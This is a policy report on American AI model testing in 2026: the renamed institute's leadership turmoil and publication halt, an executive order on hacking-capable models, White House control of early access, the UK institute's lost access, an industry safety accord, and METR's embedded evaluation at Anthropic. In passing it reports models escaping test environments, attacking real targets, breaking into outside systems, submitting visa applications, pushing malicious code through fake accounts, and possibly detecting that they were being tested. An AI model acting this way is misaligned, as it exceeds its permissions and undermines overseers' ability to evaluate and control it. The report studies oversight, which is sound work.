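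This renaming barely changed the institute's tasks. In November NIST still listed serving as industry's point of contact, making voluntary agreements, working on demonstrable risks and defending against foreign regulation. In the clause on international standards, "SI" had replaced "AI", and a reference to NIST staff had replaced the name of one of NIST's laboratories. The important changes in 2026 were to the institute's leadership and its freedom to publish.

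### Directors and money in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the institute, but he was out four days later. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A department official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in to remove Burns, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

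Burns had worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he might reasonably have seemed too close to them to oversee the institute's tests of their models. But the department knew this when it chose him, and it could have kept him out of decisions about his former employers. If Transformer's account is right, other companies also had reason to wonder whether the institute's treatment of them would depend on their standing with the White House.

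On 20 July the department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. An official said the appointment had always been meant to be temporary. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out. It remains unclear which account is right. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but the institute still had none in November.

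Despite this turnover, the institute had strong technical staff. Transformer described them as some of the strongest in Washington and cited Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. The institute also had help from elsewhere in government through the taskforce on AI and national security that it leads. The taskforce began with experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

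Funding was a more persistent problem. Congress provided $10 million a year, and the institute received another $5 million in 2026, half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. In April members of the House asked their colleagues to maintain and increase the institute's funding, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They argued that NIST and the institute could support American competitiveness and the AI Action Plan. OpenAI also asked policymakers to strengthen the institute. By July a House bill would have raised its funding to $20 million. That was the most the committee's spending limits allowed, and about a quarter of the budget of the institute's British counterpart.

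### The halt in publication

When the institute announced its new agreements in May 2026, Fall said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. In June the White House stopped the institute from publishing its reports on models.

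The Wall Street Journal revealed the order on 9 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the Journal's report that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier and which gave the security agencies a central role in testing. The institute could still evaluate models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but did not explain why the institute had to stop publishing.

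The Journal linked the order to fears that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, and criminals might use even a high score to choose a model. But the British institute had published detailed scores for Mythos Preview in April without giving anyone instructions. The officials could have held back sensitive details and let the institute publish the rest.

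Rivalry within the government may have mattered as much. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order assigned a new group work the institute was already doing. If two parts of a government want control of the same tests, the one that publishes has an advantage with Congress and the press, and stopping its reports removes that advantage. The evidence for this motive is only circumstantial.

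The halt was only partial. The institute released its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's article, and a joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

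The two institutes could still work together quickly. Their joint assessment came out a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the planned release of its weights. It also gave the average score of leading American models with their safeguards disabled. The administration was evidently willing to publish some sensitive results when they showed a Chinese model falling behind.

Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick in August that the institute had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover its abilities, safeguards and security, but not Chinese Communist Party talking points. Trump's AI Action Plan had specifically asked for such research, though the words "as appropriate" left officials free not to publish it.

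On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His request came before the questions from Congress that the Associated Press dated to August. Budd supported the security agencies' new role and wanted the National Security Agency and the institute to work together. He argued that open findings helped other researchers build on the work, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

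In a sharper letter on 13 August, Khanna asked specifically why Burns and Fall had left, why the information about the agreements had been removed and why reports were blocked. He also asked how the department would deal with dangerous Chinese models while the institute had no permanent director, citing reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. He wanted answers by 1 September. In November the Associated Press still said the institute had stopped publishing its research.

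The halt makes it much harder to judge the access agreements. Even if the institute tested every new American model thoroughly in the second half of 2026, the public would know little about it unless the companies or the British institute reported it. This gives companies more control over what the public learns, because a system card may be the only public account of an American government test.

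### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. The AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Reuters had reported in October that officials from the institute would move to the White House. The institute officially remains part of the Commerce Department.

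Some people see advantages in the arrangement. Being closer to Trump could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, as ABC News noted. Its lack of influence was a problem. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, the institute had apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. But by Transformer's account, the decision resulted from a contest among advisers and business leaders with access to the president, and the tests had little effect on it. Officials who report directly to the White House might at least be present when the next such decision is made.

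British experience gives this argument some support. Leung advised the prime minister while helping to run the British institute, and few people have complained that this corrupted its tests. Good technical advice is also more useful when it reaches the person making the decision.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. It said instead that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

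No public evidence shows that anyone in the White House has changed a test result, but the informality of the arrangement is still worrying. A formal transfer would have to specify who appoints the director, who decides what to test and who may see the results, while an informal request leaves these questions unanswered. If a researcher softens a conclusion after a phone call, there may be no record of it. If the institute were still publishing its methods and results, as it did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, outsiders could at least check whether its conclusions followed from its data.

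The arrangement would be easier to defend if the institute had a permanent director and regularly published reports. It could then advise the president privately and still give the public a version of its findings to compare with what the government did.

### Whether narrower tasks saved the institutes

Supporters of the American institute could argue in 2025 that its narrower tasks had saved it. Its founding order was no longer in force, its director had left, and the new administration disliked much of what people meant by "AI safety". An institute that helped industry and monitored China was easier for that administration to keep. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties.

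Events over the following year mostly supported them. The institute kept testing models, renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and signed three more. Budd's letter shows that it had also gained a Republican defender, who particularly valued its work on Chinese models. The change probably helped the institute survive, though nobody has shown that the administration would have closed it if it had kept its old name and wider interests.

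The opposing claim, that narrower mandates stripped the institutes of their work, is true of some subjects, above all bias. But it is a poor explanation of what went wrong in Washington in 2026, when the White House stopped reports on American models' abilities in hacking and biological weapons. The narrower mandate had kept both subjects as top priorities. Burns's removal and the small budget were also unrelated to the range of risks the institute covered.

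Narrowing the institute's work to national security probably helped it survive in 2025, but may have made it easier to push aside a year later. If the purpose of testing is national security, the National Security Agency has an obvious claim to do it, and secrecy seems natural. An institute that also studied AI's effects on consumers and workers would have had tasks that no intelligence agency wanted, and a stronger reason to report to the public.

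Britain narrowed its institute similarly and brought in a director from an intelligence agency, but the institute kept its funding and continued to study loss of control and publish its work. A focus on security therefore does not have to silence an institute. The British institute had far more money and steadier leadership, and ministers believed Britain got early access to models because of the institute's reputation with AI developers. That gave them a practical reason to leave the researchers alone, though no law requires them to.

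## How the White House took control of early access in 2026

In June 2026, while the White House was stopping the American institute from publishing its reports, it was also setting up another way to decide who would see new models first. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Officials called the arrangements voluntary throughout.

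### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Most of the order concerns the government's own computer defences and a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find and repair software flaws. The part on new models gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for companies.

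The benchmark measures how well a model can hack. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because no other ability counts, a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although both institutes had tested for biological risks since 2024.

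Under the framework, a company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who will get the model early and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. Some news reports described them instead as a period before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could give the government two days and still meet the terms. Nothing in the order requires a company to delay or change a model that does badly in the tests.

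Under another clause, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. A standard clause at the end provides that the order gives nobody rights they could enforce against the government in court. Companies that stay out therefore face no penalty under the order, but those that take part cannot rely on it if officials treat them unfairly.

Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order directs the agency to develop the benchmark whether or not they agree. That is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test whenever it wants, but for unreleased models the agency depends on what the company chooses to share.

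The Federation of American Scientists objected in October to the NSA director both setting the standard and judging models against it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, should assess the evaluation standards. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order contains no such criteria, although early access to the best hacking model available could be worth a great deal to a bank or a security company.

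The order does not mention the American institute, which had signed its three new testing agreements four weeks earlier. The agencies in charge had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but the NSA was to decide which models mattered.

### The abandoned draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared that it would get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

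Reports disagree about whether the draft would have made testing compulsory, but the version that leaked that week was no more compulsory than the order Trump signed. The leaked text, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, makes the framework explicitly voluntary and has the same clause ruling out mandatory licences as the signed order. Sources who spoke to CyberScoop also described a voluntary system. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the draft as 90 days of mandatory testing, and SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that it called on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release, although 90 days is the maximum in the leaked text. The White House never released the draft, according to CBS News, so an even earlier version may have been stricter.

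The two texts are almost identical, except that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. The shorter period would ease the government's workload. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have had about six models to test at any one time with a 90-day review, and about two with a 30-day review. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubted whether the American institute had the resources to review every model in the queue. But evaluators lose two months in which they could have run slower studies or checked a company's repairs.

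The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that a review would slow down the companies that took part, and that choosing trusted partners would let officials favor some companies over others, but they thought these drawbacks were acceptable. Without the order, they argued, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms officials set case by case. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who had called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". They also predicted that a sudden threat would push the White House into improvising. Trump signed the 30-day version of the order a week after their article appeared, too late to prevent the improvising.

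### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export law, which the order did not affect. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response. The restrictions applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department lifted them on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had by then spent much of the month meeting officials in Washington and had accepted conditions set by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

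Before those restrictions ended, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked one of the country's AI companies to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" it, according to a source quoted in the article. The source said that the government was acting because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos, and denied that the government was becoming stricter in general.

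OpenAI complied but made its dissatisfaction public. Its announcement said that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Press reports went further, saying that officials approved the partners. If OpenAI only informed the government, it still chose the partners itself. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

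The process had no rules for OpenAI to consult. The executive order had promised a framework by August, but OpenAI's executives told journalists in late June that none existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a source confirmed on 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI released the model widely two days later. The process delayed general access by about two weeks.

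The change in who decided on early access was greater than the two-week delay, which was modest and may have been sensible for a model that was very good at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported on 18 July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had previously chosen their own early users, Anthropic through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak.

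In Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, an administration official denied that the government had taken over. The official said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and pointed to the executive order as proof.

### A framework that only participants can read

The White House said it had finalised the framework on 1 August, the last day the order allowed. Three days later officials went through it with companies, which learned that it covered only closed models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. Axios' sources said that during the 30-day review, the framework limits which employees can use a model, requires the model to be stored in a high-security environment and calls for detailed logs of everyone who gains access. Officials from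 several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the version they would release. This would make evaluators less likely to receive an unfinished model, as happened with o1 in 2024. But a company that hands over a nearly finished model has less time to fix it before release and is probably less willing to consider a delay.

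The White House decided to give the details only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that this left researchers, other companies and America's allies unsure what the framework involved. The sources could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, so the British institute did not know whether the framework allowed it to see a covered model before release.

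Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government then released 132 pages of records, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two White House officials who took part in the discussions.

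Later in September the two sides reached an agreement in the case. But around the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to Protect Democracy declining to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

The government has a good case for keeping some of this secret. If companies knew the exact hacking threshold, one could adjust a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service would learn what the NSA can measure. But these reasons do not apply to a list of participating companies, the usual length of a review or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed the framework or whether officials have applied it evenly.

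### In what sense the system is voluntary

The administration is right to call the system voluntary in the sense that no law requires a company to submit a model under the framework and the order sets no penalty for refusing. But the claim that companies alone decide on releases is much harder to accept after GPT-5.6. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request. It disliked the arrangement, and it released the model widely only after the administration agreed.

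OpenAI may have complied partly because it thought the officials had a point. It was working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic, and in May it reportedly favoured the executive order. But it had also just seen Anthropic, its main competitor, disable two flagship models because of a Commerce Department directive. Earlier in the year, as Gizmodo recalled, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". That dispute had nothing to do with testing, but any company deciding how to answer a White House request would have remembered it.

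Meta's experience is the best evidence that a company could refuse. On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 became widely available, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 without having signed a testing agreement, and it suffered no known penalty. Officials may have considered its model less dangerous than OpenAI's. If so, a company can refuse as long as its models are not among the very best, where testing matters most. Or officials may just have been more patient with Meta. It is hard to tell without published criteria.

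Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further, claiming that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, and that it has no legal authority to do so. The public record does not quite support the first claim. In the known cases, the government delayed a general launch, influenced who got a model first or used its existing powers over exports, and Meta went ahead without an agreement. The legal objection is stronger, because although a government needs no statute to make a request, a request that a company cannot safely refuse works like a rule, and Congress has not passed such a rule.

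The system is best described as voluntary in law but partly compulsory in practice, at least for the companies with the most capable models. The White House pressured them without relying on the access agreements of 2024 and 2026, which contained no terms for holding back a model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again a general and a restricted version of the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model was more capable at hacking than any the company had released before. Only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly, and Anthropic said in its announcement that they were all in the United States for the time being.

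The British institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch. It could test Fable 5.1 afterwards, like any customer, but that version's safeguards block many of the requests an evaluator would use to test hacking ability. The institute would first have had to find a way around them, as it had begun to do with Fable 5 in June. METR, a non-profit American evaluator, had tested the new model for other risks before release, so a lack of time does not explain the omission very well.

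The omission became public about a week later. On 9 September the journalist Ross Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the institute, although it had given access to similar American organisations. The news prompted fears of growing protectionism among American developers. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called it the first time that Anthropic had bypassed the institute. That overlooks Claude 3 in March 2024, but Mythos 5.1 was the first known case since the company began regularly sharing its models, and it was a lapse under the definition used here.

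On 22 September, OpenAI released its GPT-6 models and Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at around the same time. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

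By then, Anthropic had declined to submit a second model within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The model was presumably Opus 5.5. What happened with GPT-6 is less clear. The institute published findings on GPT-6 Astra before the end of September, so it had the model within days of its release at the latest. OpenAI might have supplied it before the request arrived, or the institute might have tested the version on sale.

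The companies said very little. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic had written in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, by then the director of the British institute, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

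### The official reason for the request

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official justified this by saying that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The official's account of the policy conflicts with events in the previous months. The British institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and in July Narayan told MPs that such early access was routine. Either the policy was only a few weeks old, or the government had not been enforcing it.

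The security argument is more reasonable. If a model can find thousands of software flaws, the country that gets it first can repair its own systems before anyone else knows about the flaws. The order of access also resembles the one in Executive Order 14409, under which the American government gets a covered model before "other trusted partners". The White House may have treated the British institute as one of those partners and told it to wait.

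But the institute wanted the models in order to test them. It had found many weaknesses in safeguards, and finding them protects American users as well as British ones. The weights also don't need to leave America for such tests. The July incident, when models attacked real targets during one of the institute's tests, would have been a better reason for caution, but the official did not mention it in the remarks that Politico reported.

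Waiting for the American review could also leave the British institute no time to test a model before release. If the American government keeps a model for the full 30 days and the company launches it on the thirty-first, the institute gets its turn only on launch day. Under such a policy, Britain could keep its early access only if companies added a further period for it, which they are unlikely to volunteer while racing each other.

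### A company's decision or a government's request

Britain's remedies depend on who was responsible for the missing tests. If Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos 5.1, Britain could try to persuade the company to reconsider, publicise the refusal or pass a law making testing a condition of selling the model in Britain. If the White House was responsible, the main remedy is diplomacy, and a British law might make matters worse because it could leave a company unable to satisfy both governments.

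The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is mixed. Early reports said Anthropic had declined to submit the model. The company also had its own reasons for caution, having paused some external hacking tests after the July incident, and it withheld the model more than three weeks before the first report of a government request.

Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and said that it was working with the government to widen access. Two months earlier, the government had lifted restrictions on Anthropic's previous models only after the company accepted conditions. Politico, as Stan relays it, treated the limit on Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the White House's request. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, dates the White House's decision to late September and says that Anthropic restricted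 British access afterwards. Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September, so that order of events is impossible unless the White House had made the request privately some weeks before it became public.

The government therefore probably influenced the Mythos 5.1 decision, but this is not established. The case for government influence is stronger for Opus 5.5, which came out at about the time the request became known. If OpenAI withheld any GPT-6 model, the request is also the obvious explanation.

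The White House requested the lapse, but Anthropic and OpenAI could have refused and accepted the consequences. Although some headlines called the request a ban, no known order or law backed it. According to Kommersant, which cites Politico, the companies did not object. This was understandable, since they needed the administration's goodwill for their next launch. But for three years they had told the British government that they valued its institute's work, and they had presented that work as evidence that voluntary testing was effective.

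The British government could not do much either, since nobody had broken a written agreement with it. Reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the request also applied to Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. The official's argument about American companies would apply equally to Google, and a request to DeepMind would have conflicted with the most definite written promise Britain had obtained.

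### After the reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to Reuters' account of the story in The Straits Times. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed it. The request had been public for only 17 days, but if it was the reason for the decision on Mythos 5.1, it had been in force for at least six weeks.

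The reports do not explain the reversal. British ministers had reason to press for it, and the administration was becoming less hostile to oversight in general. On 9 October its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The White House had restricted and then restored Britain's access without changing any law or agreement, and could do so again.

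On the same day, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, which could cause a new dispute with Washington. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, and Lutnick had told the American institute to guard against burdensome foreign rules. In such a dispute, Washington could easily withdraw early access, and British ministers would know this when deciding how hard to push.

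Permission to share a model also doesn't show that the model was shared. Later in October, both Anthropic and the institute published comparisons between Mythos 5 and newer models. They agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved the most aggressively, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but disagreed about whether the newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they had detected that they were being tested. The institute could clearly still study recent models, but it may have done this work after their release.

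It is therefore unclear whether Britain regained early access to the models that companies released between October and December 2026. The best place to check is the models' system cards, since Anthropic and OpenAI have named the institute in earlier ones. To settle the question, a card would have to show that the institute had the model before launch, and preferably for how long. A general statement that the company works with the institute, or an undated test result, would not be enough.

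The reversal came too late for Mythos 5.1. By 11 October, selected American organisations had been using the model for almost six weeks, and the public had been using the same model with stronger safeguards. The British institute could still look for faults in it, but Anthropic could no longer fix them before anyone had the chance to exploit them.

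## Safety accords, private evaluators and laws

On 29 September 2026, five days after the White House's request about British testing became public, leaders of six technology companies joined President Trump in signing a safety accord. Private evaluators and new laws now also do some of what government testing was supposed to do. The same four conditions apply to the accord, the evaluators and the laws: a right to access the model, the means and independence to establish the facts, consequences for the release, and the ability to survive a change of government or of a company's interests.

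### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, with a second page for signatures. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connected the accord with a series of incidents in which models under test had reached outside systems. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

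Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed.
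3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

This is closer to financial auditing than to the work of the two institutes. The external auditor examines the company's controls and need not test the model itself. The controls could work as intended on a model that is still too dangerous to release. The accord also doesn't tie the audit to a launch, so the audit might happen months after the model is released. The company chooses the auditor, and the reproduced text contains no promise to publish the results or show them to a government.

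Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Three months earlier, the administration had been pressing Meta to submit its models for government review. Meta may have preferred an arrangement that let it pick its own examiner, although the accord calls for more from Meta's board than the government testing agreements do.

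Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but their companies did not sign it. Microsoft had made agreements with both government institutes in May, so the missing signature can hardly mean that it opposes outside testing in general.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). House Speaker Mike Johnson sounded tougher, mentioning "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the accord contains none. It says only that turning the steps into laws or regulations may make sense over time.

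### Incident reports and the first deadlines

In October the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. An Anthropic model under test had prompted the order by submitting visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

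They had no new rule for enforcing this. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, was to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology.

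A good incident reporting system would be valuable, since the companies learned about some of their models' worst behaviour only when it happened. Reports can help evaluators decide what to test in the next model. But they come after a harm or near miss, so they cannot replace testing that model before people use it.

On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed dates for the accord's commitments. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, replaced xAI on the list of signatories. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said only that the board "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets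 deadline for external auditor*.

The accord has no clear penalty for a company that misses a date, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The task force could complain in public, and the administration could use powers it already has, as it did in June when it restricted Anthropic's models under export law. But either could happen to a company that had met every deadline. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might get into legal trouble for deceiving customers or investors, though a court would be punishing the false claim and not the missed date.

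Meeting a deadline may also require little of a company. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve, receive the first report a year later and still have met its commitment.

Still, the dates are an improvement on most earlier promises, because they are easier to check than a phrase like "early or priority access". In January anyone can ask six companies who their auditor is, and a company without an answer will look bad.

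### METR inside Anthropic

The most ambitious private arrangement began in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic let staff of METR, the non-profit evaluator, work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes their access as employee-like and compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, which, unlike a bank, can send the evaluators away. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the six evaluators workspace and company equipment.

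This is a large step from METR's earlier work with the company. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and written replies to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Someone working inside the company can come across problems that nobody thought to mention and that an evaluator working from documents might not know to ask about.

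Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR says it took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported. The White House's deadline for companies to "hire" an auditor is in some tension with this financial independence. Being paid by a client gives an auditor a reason to please it, but an auditor that takes no payment needs other funding. METR has plenty for now, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, around seven times what Congress gives the American institute in a year.

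Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. These terms had their first big test on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

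That matters for testing before release, because faster progress leaves evaluators less time with each generation of models. But readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but it would also justify hiding almost anything of interest about how a leading AI company works.

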